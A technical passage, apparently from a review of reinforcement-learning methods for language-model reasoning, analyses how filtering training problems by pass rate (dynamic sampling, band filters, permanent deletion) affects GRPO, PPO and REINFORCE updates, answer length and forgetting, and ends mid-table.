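The conditions used to estimate pass rates should match the training conditions. The Olmo team used the same sampling settings for both. But some developers change the length limit during training. Mistral raised the length that Magistral Medium could use without a penalty from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then to 32,000. A pass rate estimated under the first limit could be too low for the last.

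### Drift

Drift is the growing mismatch between a fixed training set and an improving policy. Suppose that training multiplies the odds of success on every problem by nine. Real training is less uniform, but the example shows the size of the problem:

| Pass rate before training | Pass rate after training |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 |
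| 0.80 | 0.97 |

If a filter had kept only problems with original pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8, their pass rates would now range from 0.69 to 0.97. The filter would have removed the problems that are now most useful, which had original pass rates of around 0.1. This fits the result of Bae and colleagues, who found no improvement over unfiltered training when they selected problems once with the initial model.

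Dynamic sampling can't repair this on its own, because it removes problems that have become too easy but can't restore any that were deleted before training. Mistral trained Magistral Medium in several stages. As the model improved, Mistral removed completely solved problems and brought back harder ones it had filtered out earlier. *Magistral* doesn't compare this with a fixed training set, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

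### Problems that become solvable during training

In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied problems that go from no correct rollouts to at least one. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a fixed set of 1,024 problems from DAPO's dataset for ten updates, with eight rollouts per problem. They returned to the step where these jumps were most common and continued training from it several times, changing only the random sampling. To measure the jumps, they gave the model 64 attempts at each problem.

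An average of 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved in one set of continuations, and about 118 in another. A similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started from a checkpoint at which 696 problems were unsolved. Over five continuations, an average of 14.9% of these, or about 103 problems, were later solved. A filter that removed every unsolved problem at that checkpoint would have removed the ones that were later solved.

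But a jump may not mean that the model learned something. A problem with a constant pass rate of 0.01 can easily look unsolved in one test of 64 attempts and solved in the next. If only luck changed, about as many problems should go from solved to unsolved as from unsolved to solved. The counts in the Qwen experiment were nearly equal, with 116 reverse changes against the 120 jumps and about 103 against the 118. Zhu and colleagues give no reverse count for Llama. The clearest sign of real progress comes from Math-Beyond, a separate test set with 134 initially unsolved problems. In the better set of continuations, an average of 12 of them were solved, while about 5 problems went from solved to unsolved.

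Both explanations are reasons not to delete the problem permanently. Either the model improved and the problem became useful after filtering, or the problem was never impossible and the first result was bad luck.

However, the experiment didn't delete any problems, so it can't measure the effect of deleting them. In these runs, which had no KL penalty, an unsolved problem gave no training signal until the model first solved it. Any real progress towards that first success must therefore have come from other problems, and would probably have happened without the unsolved one. Filtering out the problem removes the signal it would give after the first success, when it begins to produce groups with both correct and incorrect attempts and could teach the model to solve it reliably.

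A pass rate of zero also hides differences between problems. Zhu and colleagues found that when a model failed at a problem it would soon solve, it tended to spread its probability over more possible next tokens early in the response than when it failed at a problem that stayed unsolved. The difference is modest. In an experiment with programming problems, a related measure ranked a soon-to-be-solved problem above one that stayed unsolved about 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Developers can't yet use this measure to decide with much confidence which unsolved problems are safe to delete.

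### Choosing the hardest problems on a fixed budget

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) asked which problems a developer should choose if they can use only 10% of them. They estimated pass rates with the model before training, using five attempts per problem for GSM8K, a set of 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems. They then compared training on the easiest tenth, the hardest tenth, a tenth from around the median and a random tenth. The hardest tenth consists of the problems with the lowest estimated pass rates, with no minimum, so it can include problems the model never solved in those attempts.

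Every run had 1,000 updates, each with one problem and eight rollouts. The table shows the gain in GSM8K test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest | Median | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Training on the hardest problems gave the best result for all four models. The paper's abstract cites gains of up to 47%, but the largest gain in its results is 40.3 points, for Llama. The advantage over a random selection was between 1 and 5 points, much smaller than the advantage over the easiest problems. On a second task, tracking objects as they are swapped, the advantage over a random selection was larger for two of three models, but the selected tenth contained only about a dozen problems. On half of the AIME 2025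 competition, Qwen3-4B solved 6 of 15 problems within eight attempts after training on the hardest tenth, compared with 5 before training.

Pikus and colleagues explain the results by the share of updates with mixed groups, meaning groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. On GSM8K, this share was between 30% and 55% for the hardest problems and between 4% and 21% for the easiest, which the models soon solved every time. Across all models and selections, a higher share was associated with a larger gain.

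The hardest problems were therefore far from impossible, even though many of them probably had no successes in the five initial attempts. In a related test with 1,000 GSM8K problems, between 34% and 41% had estimated pass rates below 25%, which means at most one success in five attempts. If at least a third of these had no successes, the hardest tenth of the dataset, which produced the largest gains, would consist entirely of problems that a filter with a minimum pass rate would have removed.

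The related test also supports an upper limit on pass rates. Qwen3-4B scored 84% on GSM8K when trained only on the problems with pass rates below 25%, compared with 77% when trained on all 1,000 problems. Phi-4 scored 92% with the filtered set and 85% with the full set, while Qwen3-8B's scores differed by only one point.

These results may not carry over to harder datasets. GSM8K is easy for current models, and gains of 30 to 40 points on it suggest that the starting scores were unusually low, perhaps partly because the models didn't present their answers in the form the verifier expected. Problems that models fail for this reason can become solvable very quickly. In a competition-level dataset like that of Bounhar and colleagues, where many problems had no successes in 16 attempts, almost all of the hardest tenth could give no signal for most of the run. Some experiments have also found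 that training on rarely solved problems does harm.

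## What filtering changes in the training signal

With GRPO and a reward that depends only on correctness, dynamic sampling doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the groups it discards would have added nothing to it. It does make the update larger and less noisy. Most of the selection therefore comes from GRPO itself. This result depends on several conditions, and many training recipes break at least one.

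### The average update with and without filtering

Let g be the contribution of one group to the reward part of the update. A uniform group has g = 0, which *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states as a formal proposition. Let q again be the average probability that a prompt from the training set yields a mixed group. Plain GRPO uses every group, so its average contribution per group is

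E[g] = q × E[g | mixed] + (1 − q) × 0

Dynamic sampling uses only mixed groups, so its average contribution is E[g | mixed]. Rearranging gives

E[g | mixed] = E[g] / q

Since q is a single number for the whole training set, dividing by it changes the length of the average update but not its direction.

Dynamic sampling does not change the mix of problems among the mixed groups. In the earlier example, half the problems have a pass rate of 0.5 and half have a pass rate of 0.02. With eight rollouts per prompt, a plain GRPO batch of 512 prompts contains on average 254 mixed groups from the first half and 38 from the second. A full batch under dynamic sampling contains on average 445 and 67. The rarely solved problems supply 13% of the mixed groups in both cases.

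This holds only if the kept groups are a fair sample of all mixed groups. DAPO's procedure meets this condition if it draws prompts at random and keeps the first mixed groups in the order it drew them. A system that filled its batch with whichever groups finished first would favor problems with short answers, which would shift the direction of the update.

### Step size and noise

In the example, plain GRPO adds up 292 useful contributions and divides by 512, while dynamic sampling adds up 512 and divides by 512. This makes the systematic part of the update 1.75 times as large. Random differences between groups partly cancel, so the noise grows by a factor of only 1.32 (the square root of 1.75) and falls by about a quarter relative to the signal. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) likewise notes that as more groups become uniform, the effective batch shrinks and the gradient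 estimate becomes more variable.

Measured shares of mixed groups imply somewhat larger factors. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026), about 34% of groups were mixed over the first 200 steps for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and 44% to 49% for two larger models. At these shares, dynamic sampling would have made the average update about 2.9 times as large for the smallest model and 2.0 to 2.3 times as large for the others.

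However, the policy may not move that much further. Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. A constant factor in the gradients therefore largely cancels, leaving the improvement in the signal-to-noise ratio. In the example, progress per update would rise by a factor closer to 1.32 than to 1.75.

Experiments on batch size suggest how much reducing noise helps. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares GRPO runs with 64 to 1,024 prompts per batch. When the learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size, the runs improved at about the same rate per training response. Larger batches therefore needed fewer updates but about the same number of rollouts. Beyond about 2,000 prompts, the reduction in noise also began to level off. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and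 colleagues, 2026) also got its best results with square-root scaling. A constant learning rate was slower, and one that grew in proportion to the batch size was unstable. These results are consistent with Liang and colleagues' finding that dynamic sampling had no advantage over plain GRPO at an equal number of rollouts.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a test that separates the effect of rescaling from that of refilling. The team trained an 8B model on mathematics and dropped uniform groups from the loss without replacing them. Only the remaining groups would have contributed to the update anyway, so the divisor was the only thing that changed. The team then fitted a curve to accuracy on held-out problems to estimate where it would level off, and this ceiling was higher with the smaller divisor. A better choice of problems can't explain the gain,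 which leaves the size of the updates or chance. Three identical runs of the team's final recipe had ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, and most versions of that recipe with a single choice reverted reached a similar ceiling.

### How GRPO weights problems by itself

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that GRPO's average update for one problem always points in the direction that raises that problem's pass rate, p, fastest. This average update is w(p) × ∇p, where ∇p is the gradient of the pass rate. The weight w(p) determines how much a small gain in pass rate on this problem counts in training compared with the same gain on another.

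The weight follows from the formula by Bay and Yearick, in which the update equals σ times the difference between the mean directions of correct and incorrect rollouts. On average, the correct rollouts' direction is ∇p/p and the incorrect rollouts' direction is −∇p/(1 − p). Their difference is ∇p/(p(1 − p)), so

w(p) = E[σ] / (p(1 − p))

where uniform groups count with σ = 0. For very large groups, σ approaches √(p(1 − p)) and the weight approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO then maximizes 2·arcsin(√p), averaged over the training problems, instead of the average pass rate.

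The table gives the weights relative to a problem with a pass rate of 0.5. The fourth column describes a different filter, which keeps drawing new groups for the same prompt until one is mixed.

| Pass rate | Plain GRPO, G = 8 | Dynamic sampling, G = 8 | Same prompt until mixed, G = 8 | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.19 | 1.67 |
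| 0.02 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 9.22 | 3.57 |

With groups of eight, GRPO gives almost equal weight to gains in pass rate on different problems. A problem with a pass rate of 0.02 produces a mixed group, with both correct and incorrect answers, only 15% of the time, but the large advantage of each rare success makes up for this. Dynamic sampling preserves the balance because it replaces a prompt that produces a uniform group, with all answers correct or all incorrect, with a random new one. Resampling the same prompt until it produced a mixed group would divide each problem's weight by its chance of producing one and strongly favor the hardest problems. What the sampler does after a uniform group therefore affects the objective more than discarding the group does.

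It is less clear how much the weights ultimately matter. Davis and Recht point out that a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum under any weighting, since every weighted objective is highest when the model always answers correctly. But the weights affect how training approaches that optimum, and real training runs stop long before reaching it.

### The claim that filtering over-penalizes wrong answers

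Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, argue that dynamic sampling does change the balance within a prompt. On hard problems, they say, it amplifies the penalty for wrong answers more than the reward for right ones, so the model learns to avoid its observed mistakes instead of building on its rare successes. They prove that filtering multiplies the average advantage of correct and incorrect rollouts by

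α⁺ = 1 / (1 − p^(G−1)) and α⁻ = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))

At G = 8 and p = 0.1, α⁺ is almost exactly 1 and α⁻ is 1.92. These are averages per rollout, but filtering also changes how many rollouts of each kind remain. In practice, every group it removes at this pass rate contains eight wrong answers. The share of wrong answers therefore falls from 0.90 among all rollouts to 0.82 among those kept, while the share of right answers rises from 0.10 to 0.18.

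| Rollouts at G = 8, p = 0.1 | Share | Average advantage | Share × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all groups | 0.10 | +2.09 | +0.209 |
| Incorrect, all groups | 0.90 | −0.23 | −0.209 |
| Correct, mixed groups only | 0.18 | +2.09 | +0.368 |
| Incorrect, mixed groups only | 0.82 | −0.45 | −0.368 |

The total weights of correct and incorrect rollouts both rise by a factor of 1.76, which is 1 divided by the chance of a mixed group at this pass rate. This relationship holds for any p and G. For incorrect rollouts, the factor 1 − (1 − p)^(G−1) in the share cancels with the same factor in the divisor of α⁻. The corresponding factor for correct rollouts cancels in the same way.

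A formula in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) leads to the same conclusion more directly. If k of N rollouts are correct, each correct one has the advantage √((N − k)/k) and each incorrect one −√(k/(N − k)). The advantages of the correct rollouts add up to √(k(N − k)), and those of the incorrect rollouts to −√(k(N − k)). Rewards and penalties therefore cancel in every mixed group, and removing uniform groups can't change that.

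Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a related effect in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. The average reward in mixed groups overstates a hard problem's pass rate because groups with no successes are excluded. At G = 8 and a true pass rate of 0.1, mixed groups have an average success rate of 0.18. Yang, Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO gives correct answers to hard problems too little credit, but they also state that the bias disappears when uniform groups are included. In this example, a correct answer's advantage before division by the standard deviation averages 0.79 instead of the ideal 0.90. Nearly all of this shortfall comes from including the rollout in its own baseline. When no group is left out, this multiplies the average advantage on every problem by 7/8.

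Gan and colleagues' remedy may still be useful, although their diagnosis doesn't hold for the update as a whole. They double the advantage of correct answers in groups where fewer than half the rollouts are correct and otherwise leave DAPO unchanged. They trained two Qwen3 base models for 200 steps with groups of 16 and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics tests.

| Multiplier for correct answers | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
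|---|---|---|
| 1 (DAPO) | 34.6 | 41.5 |
| 1.5 | 39.0 | 44.9 |
| 2 | 39.6 | 46.9 |
| 2.5 | 36.3 | 44.5 |

A gain of about 5 points for both models is large for such a small change. Gan and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which probably inflates all the scores somewhat, but the consistent pattern across multipliers makes chance a less likely explanation for the gain.

Unlike dynamic sampling, the remedy shifts the objective towards hard problems. By the formulas above, doubling the reward side multiplies the average update from an affected group by 2 − p, or 1.9 at a pass rate of 0.1. If this shift is why the remedy helps, it should also help plain GRPO, but Gan and colleagues tested it only with DAPO. Their result is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Bae and colleagues, where the best filter discarded groups with few successes.

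### KL and entropy terms

In a run with a KL penalty, filtering strengthens the reward signal relative to the penalty. If half the groups are mixed, dynamic sampling doubles the reward signal and leaves the penalty about the same size, so a coefficient of 0.001 acts like one of 0.0005. The penalty also no longer applies directly to problems the model always solves or always fails.

The same goes for an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its word choice. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) justifies filtering on the grounds that uniform groups increase the relative weight of the KL and entropy terms and may make training less stable.

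Cheng and colleagues tested KL and entropy terms on two sets of problems. The easy set had pass rates from 0.3 to 0.6, and on the hard set the initial model solved each problem at most once in 16 attempts. On the easy set, using both terms gave the best reward. On the hard set, they made training unstable, even when they excluded uniform groups, in which every attempt gets the same reward. Removing both terms there made training more stable and raised the reward. Excluding uniform groups from the terms therefore reduces the instability but doesn't eliminate it. The final recipe for both sets has no zero-variance filter.

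*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates the KL term by training only on problems that give no reward signal. The training set, Zero-Variance MATH, contains 190 problems from the MATH collection that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved in either all of 512 attempts or none. In GRPO training with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the advantage signal vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update. The paper concludes that such problems mainly limit how far the policy moves and don't improve its ability. This supports the theory, though the penalty has little distance to correct when a run starts at the reference model.

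Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on four olympiad problems it had never solved in extensive sampling. The reward and the policy loss stayed at zero, so only the KL term updated the model. Yet the model soon produced answers of fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest this happened because short answers incur a smaller KL penalty.

That explanation is incomplete, because the reference model's wrong answers ran to more than 10,000 tokens on competition problems, and a penalty for leaving the reference model should discourage shorter answers. The optimizer may have magnified tiny gradients into full-sized steps, as Adam can when there is no larger signal. The plot's caption refers to the minimum response length, so typical answers may have shortened less. In a normal training set, mixed groups would usually outweigh this effect, but it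 is a reason not to assume that uniform groups are harmless when a KL term is present.

### Length penalties and token averaging

DAPO's filter also discards groups in which every answer is correct but the length penalty makes the rewards unequal. This can remove a large training signal, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all 16 answers are correct and one loses 0.1 points for its length. Its advantage is −3.87, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer. Dropping these groups therefore removes a strong pressure to keep answers short on easy problems. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) instead explores a relative length reward to get a signal from groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

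Some recipes add up the loss over all tokens in a batch and divide by the number of tokens, as *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes. Tokens in uniform groups have zero advantage but still count in the divisor, so removing them makes the update larger. If half the groups are mixed and average 5,000 tokens per answer, while the uniform ones average 10,000, removing the uniform groups triples the update instead of doubling it, as it would if the lengths were equal. The direction of each batch's update stays the same, but a batch with many long failures no longer gets a smaller update, so the average direction across batches can shift slightly. The objective in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) divides by the number of tokens in each group separately, so uniform groups don't affect the others.

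### Band filters and permanent deletion

A band filter discards groups that would have produced a reward signal, so it changes the objective even in plain GRPO. The band that worked best for Bae and colleagues was 0.3 to 0.7. With groups of 16 and no filter, a gain in pass rate on a problem solved 10% of the time has about 1.5 times the weight of the same gain on a problem solved half the time. With that filter, it has about 0.05 times the weight, because the harder problem reaches the five successes needed to fall within the band less than 2% of the time. This thirtyfold reduction means that noise reduction alone can't explain the gains from band filters.

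*ReNCE* (2026) reports a gain from a different band, keeping prompts with at least one success and no more than 50% successes. This filter clearly outperformed one that removed only uniform groups. The training method contrasts correct and incorrect rollouts but isn't GRPO. Bae and colleagues found no benefit from an upper limit alone, but their one-sided filters kept groups with no successes, so the two results don't directly conflict.

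Permanently deleting problems also changes the objective for later steps. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* removes a problem from all later passes once its pass rate reaches 0.9, and reports a higher estimated performance ceiling with this rule than without it. At that pass rate, a group of 16 answers would still include both correct and incorrect ones 81% of the time, so the rule discards training signal that dynamic sampling would keep. If the model later gets worse at a deleted problem, training no longer corrects it directly.

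### REINFORCE and PPO

REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO, has no baseline in its basic form. With rewards of +1 and −1, every rollout in an all-wrong group gets −1, so filtering out the group removes updates that would have changed the model.

On average, the updates from all-wrong groups point in a useful direction. The expected REINFORCE update for a prompt with pass rate p is 2∇p, half from correct rollouts and half from incorrect ones. With groups of four and a pass rate of 0.1, dropping all-wrong groups removes 73% of the incorrect half and leaves 64% of the total. At a pass rate of 0.5, it leaves 94% of the total. Before any refilling, the filter therefore shifts weight away from hard problems. But the updates it removes are very noisy, because they lower the probability of whichever wrong answers the model sampled, without a correct answer for comparison.

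Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that reducing noise matters more. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with several versions of REINFORCE, using four rollouts per prompt. Removing all-wrong groups raised the training reward most, while removing all-correct groups did little. Removing both, a version they call Reinforce-Rej, gave a slightly higher reward and steadier entropy. They compared Reinforce-Rej with plain REINFORCE and GRPO on three mathematics tests.

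| Model | REINFORCE | Reinforce-Rej | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.9 | 56.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.2 | 28.5 | 28.4 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it implicitly discards harmful prompts. The match between the last two columns supports this, but another experiment, in which they only subtracted the group's average reward, doesn't. Subtracting the average also gives every rollout in a uniform group an advantage of zero, yet the reward didn't improve and the policy moved further from the initial model. If ignoring uniform groups were enough, this version should have gained as well. The two versions also treat mixed groups differently. With one success in four, subtracting the average changes the rewards from +1 and −1 to +1.5 and −0.5. The experiments don't establish which difference matters.

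PPO also gets a signal from problems the model never solves. Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train the same small reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it always failed, with a constant reward of −0.5 and a limit of 20,000 tokens. The loss fell as the model's answers grew longer during training.

Their explanation involves a PPO setting, λ, that determines how far back from the end of an answer the final reward has an effect. At the common value of 0.95, the effect fades over roughly 20 tokens. PPO averages the loss over all T tokens of the answer, so for a wrong answer the average is roughly proportional to

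|R| / (T(1 − λ))

where R is the difference between the final reward and the value model's last prediction. With R = −0.5, this is 0.01 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. A longer failure thus has a lower loss.

However, the sampled answers are fixed during optimization, so the optimizer can't reduce the loss simply by making them longer. A more direct cause is probably that the penalty falls mainly on the last tokens, including the one that ends the answer, which makes the model less likely to stop. This effect should weaken as the value model learns to predict failure, although Fatemi and colleagues argue that its prediction converges somewhat short of the true reward.

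Dropping never-solved problems from a PPO run would therefore remove a pressure towards longer answers, which GRPO's reward signal doesn't exert on those problems. However, the experiment covered only four problems and had no successes, so it can't show whether the additional text contained useful work.

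## Longer answers and forgetting when solved problems are dropped

Dropping the problems a model has already solved saves computation, but some researchers argue that it makes answers longer, and others have found that models forget how to solve problems they once could. The evidence for forgetting is stronger because the main experiment on length has no control run.

### Why dropping easy problems might lengthen answers

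Easy problems usually have short solutions. Bounhar and colleagues argue that a training set without them links reward to long answers, so the model gradually learns to write at length even when a few lines would be enough. They also argue from information theory that, on average, each further token of working can only reduce the uncertainty about what the model's final answer will be. Without a length penalty, the model therefore has an incentive to keep writing.

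The argument from information theory is weak, since a model can also become more certain of a wrong answer, and the verifier rewards only correctness. The main argument has a gap too. GRPO compares each rollout only with other rollouts for the same problem, so it makes no direct difference that one problem takes 2,000 tokens and another takes 12,000. What counts is whether the correct rollouts for a problem are longer or shorter than the incorrect ones. Putting length in place of direction in Bay and Yearick's formula gives

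average of (advantage × length) = σ × (mean length of correct rollouts − mean length of incorrect rollouts)

To a first approximation, the model's answers to a problem grow if this value is positive and shrink if it is negative. A hard problem whose successes average 9,000 tokens and whose failures average 14,000 therefore pushes towards shorter answers, even though 9,000 tokens is long. (The formula ignores the fact that GRPO's original loss divides by the length of each rollout. Researchers disagree about how that affects length.)

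When the model solves a problem on every attempt, its rewards are all the same (σ = 0) and provide no training signal, so dropping the problem through dynamic sampling can't remove a reward signal that kept answers short. A filter that also drops problems the model usually solves could lengthen answers, but only if training on those problems encourages short answers more than training on the remaining ones does.

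### An experiment with extra easy problems

Bounhar and colleagues tested their idea on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small reasoning model that writes very long answers. They used GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt, a limit of about 16,000 tokens per rollout and no length penalty. The first stage lasted 1,050 updates on a dataset with a deliberately large share of moderately easy problems. The second lasted 255 updates on about 14,500 harder problems, in order of increasing difficulty.

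They then tested the models with a limit of 42,000 tokens. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, followed by the average length in tokens.

| Test | Initial model | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3 / 21,090 | 60.0 / 10,604 | 70.0 / 9,368 |
| Omni-MATH, hardest problems | 4.6 / 29,642 | 35.8 / 12,380 | 47.4 / 11,612 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 67.2 / 8,882 | 63.6 / 6,926 | 70.2 / 6,290 |
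| MATH-500 | 97.6 / 5,466 | 95.0 / 3,575 | 95.2 / 3,162 |
| GSM-Plus (school mathematics) | 89.1 / 1,792 | 89.2 / 2,124 | 89.0 / 1,893 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 38.6 / 2,074 | 39.9 / 2,013 | 39.5 / 1,950 |

Average answer length across the six tests fell by about half, from 11,491 tokens to 5,712. On AIME 2025, the model solved 22 of 30 problems before training, 18 after the first stage and 21 after the second, so accuracy returned to about its original level only after the model trained on the harder problems. These scores are noisy. During the first stage, accuracy on AIME 2025 reached about 70% with the 16,000-token limit, yet the final model from that stage scored 60% with a much higher limit.

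Average accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.6% after training, but the gain comes entirely from Omni-MATH. Without that test, the average fell from 73.1% to 72.8%. The initial model scored an oddly low 4.6% on Omni-MATH, where a weaker 3B model scored 35%. Its answers averaged almost 30,000 tokens, so it probably reached the token limit on many problems. The experiment therefore shows that a model can halve the length of its answers with little loss of accuracy.

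It doesn't show that the easy problems caused this, because Bounhar and colleagues report no run with the same token limit and fewer easy problems. They also removed always-solved problems, so the result isn't evidence about the effect of keeping them. The second stage counts somewhat against their explanation. If training on harder problems lengthened answers, length should have risen again in that stage, but it fell on all six tests. The brevity learned in the first stage could have persisted, or the token limit could have kept answers short throughout.

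### What a token limit does by itself

Rollouts cut off at the limit count as failures and are the longest possible, so the limit tends to make failures longer than successes. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are correct and average 9,000 tokens, while the limit cuts off the other four at 16,000. By the formula above, the pressure is 0.43 × (9,000 − 16,000), or about −3,000. This favors shorter answers even with no length penalty and no easy problems. The limit cut off more than 15% of rollouts at the start of Bounhar and colleagues' first stage.

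Other experiments confirm that length limits can make answers much shorter. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that training models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with a limit of 8,192 tokens made them 71% more token-efficient but lowered their AIME score by 4.1 points. The limit cut off more than 45% of rollouts at first and more than 10% after 200 steps. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* also found that penalizing cut-off answers under a limit of about 8,000 tokens improved token efficiency.

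In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained the 7B model distilled from R1 with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Plain GRPO shortened the model's answers, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. After they changed how the algorithm normalizes advantages, loosened the upper clipping limit and added dynamic sampling, the model recovered its original accuracy with answers more than 70% shorter. They trained on a general mathematics dataset and didn't add easy problems.

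These limits were tighter than the one Bounhar and colleagues used, so they probably put more pressure on the model to keep answers short. The answer lengths Bounhar and colleagues reported fit the same explanation reasonably well. Answers shrank by 56% on AIME 2025 and 61% on Omni-MATH, where the initial model often came close to or exceeded 16,000 tokens, but grew by 6% on GSM-Plus, where it rarely needed 2,000. The MATH-500 result is less clear, because answers there shrank by 42% from an average already far below the limit, so the model also wrote less on problems where the limit hardly mattered.

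### Shorter answers from sometimes-solved problems

Fatemi and colleagues found that training on difficult problems can also shorten answers. They proposed giving an existing reasoning model a second phase of reinforcement learning on problems it solves at least occasionally. They used PPO to train the 1.5B and 7B models distilled from R1 on only eight problems from the hardest level of MATH. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the required format, −0.5 for a wrong answer in that format, and −1 for a response without a properly formatted answer.

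| Test | 1.5B, before | 1.5B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2 / 4,842 | 81.0 / 1,965 | 92.9 / 3,718 | 90.3 / 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 / 12,104 | 30.0 / 6,752 | 53.3 / 10,510 | 51.7 / 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 / 7,847 | 69.4 / 2,936 | 89.4 / 5,674 | 88.1 / 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 / 2,597 | 53.1 / 821 | 50.7 / 1,093 | 58.1 / 701 |

Each cell again gives accuracy and average length. The smaller model's answers became 54% shorter on average, and the larger model's became 40% shorter. Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on every mathematics test and rose on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and engineering. Fatemi and colleagues chose checkpoints with short answers and reasonable accuracy, so the table shows a favorable point in each run.

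In another experiment they trained on three sets of four AIME problems, with average pass rates of 0.38, 0.25 and 0.16. Answers became shorter as accuracy improved on all three sets, even the hardest, with both PPO and GRPO. Bounhar and colleagues would instead expect training without easy problems to make answers longer.

Both sets of measurements show verbose models becoming more concise. Only the explanations differ, and both could be right for different models. For the distilled 1.5B model, correct answers to AIME 2024 problems averaged 7,462 tokens and incorrect ones 14,269. This comparison exaggerates the difference within a single problem, since harder problems produce both more failures and longer answers. But if failures are also longer on the same problem, GRPO rewards shorter answers on any problem the model sometimes solves. The reverse may be true for a model that starts with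 short answers. If its longer attempts succeed more often because it has time to check its work, training on hard problems will lengthen its answers, and removing easy problems could strengthen the effect.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) shows how strongly the training set can affect answer length. Training the same vision-language model with the same algorithm on a dataset called ViRL39k made its answers collapse in length, while adding DAPO's mathematics problems made them longer. The datasets differ in more than difficulty, so easy problems may not be the reason. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* supports Bounhar and colleagues more directly. It found that training on a single easy problem strengthened internal features associated with quick calculation and brief answers, whereas hard problems strengthened features associated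 with filler.

When Fatemi and colleagues trained with GRPO on eight MATH problems, progress stopped once the model solved all of them consistently. PPO can still push towards short answers after that point, although it pushes towards longer ones on problems the model never solves. Keeping always-solved problems to limit answer length therefore makes more sense with PPO than with GRPO.

*DLER* comes closest to directly testing how dynamic sampling affects length. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, answers in a run without dynamic sampling settled at about 2,000 tokens. With dynamic sampling, they shortened quickly, then grew until they used most of the limit. Liu and colleagues believe easy problems caused the difference by teaching the model to be too brief. These problems made up nearly 40% of the batch late in training.

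This agrees with the direction of Bounhar and colleagues' argument, but it is surprising that solved problems had any influence, since their rewards don't vary. One possible reason is that *DLER* normalizes advantages across the whole batch. If the average advantage is taken over tokens and wrong answers are longer, that average is slightly negative, and subtracting it gives small positive advantages even to groups in which every answer is correct. Plain GRPO wouldn't do this. Alternatively, the run with dynamic sampling may have progressed further because it had more useful groups per update.

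### Forgetting easy problems

A model can lose an ability even when no training signal penalizes it. Every update changes parameters that the model uses for all problems, so learning to solve one problem can make the model worse at another.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, demonstrated this first with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They trained it mostly on a few common digits, then trained it with GRPO on mostly rare ones. The chance of a correct answer within several attempts rose at first, then fell as the network got worse at the common digits.

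They ran a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the 7,500 training problems of MATH. To sort the problems by difficulty, they trained one copy of the model on the whole set, gave it 64 attempts at each problem and discarded the problems it never solved. They then trained separate copies for 512 updates on easy problems, hard problems or the full set. The table gives pass@128, the percentage of test problems solved in at least one of 128 attempts, and includes a partial repetition with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

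| Model and training data | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no further training | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Qwen, full set | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
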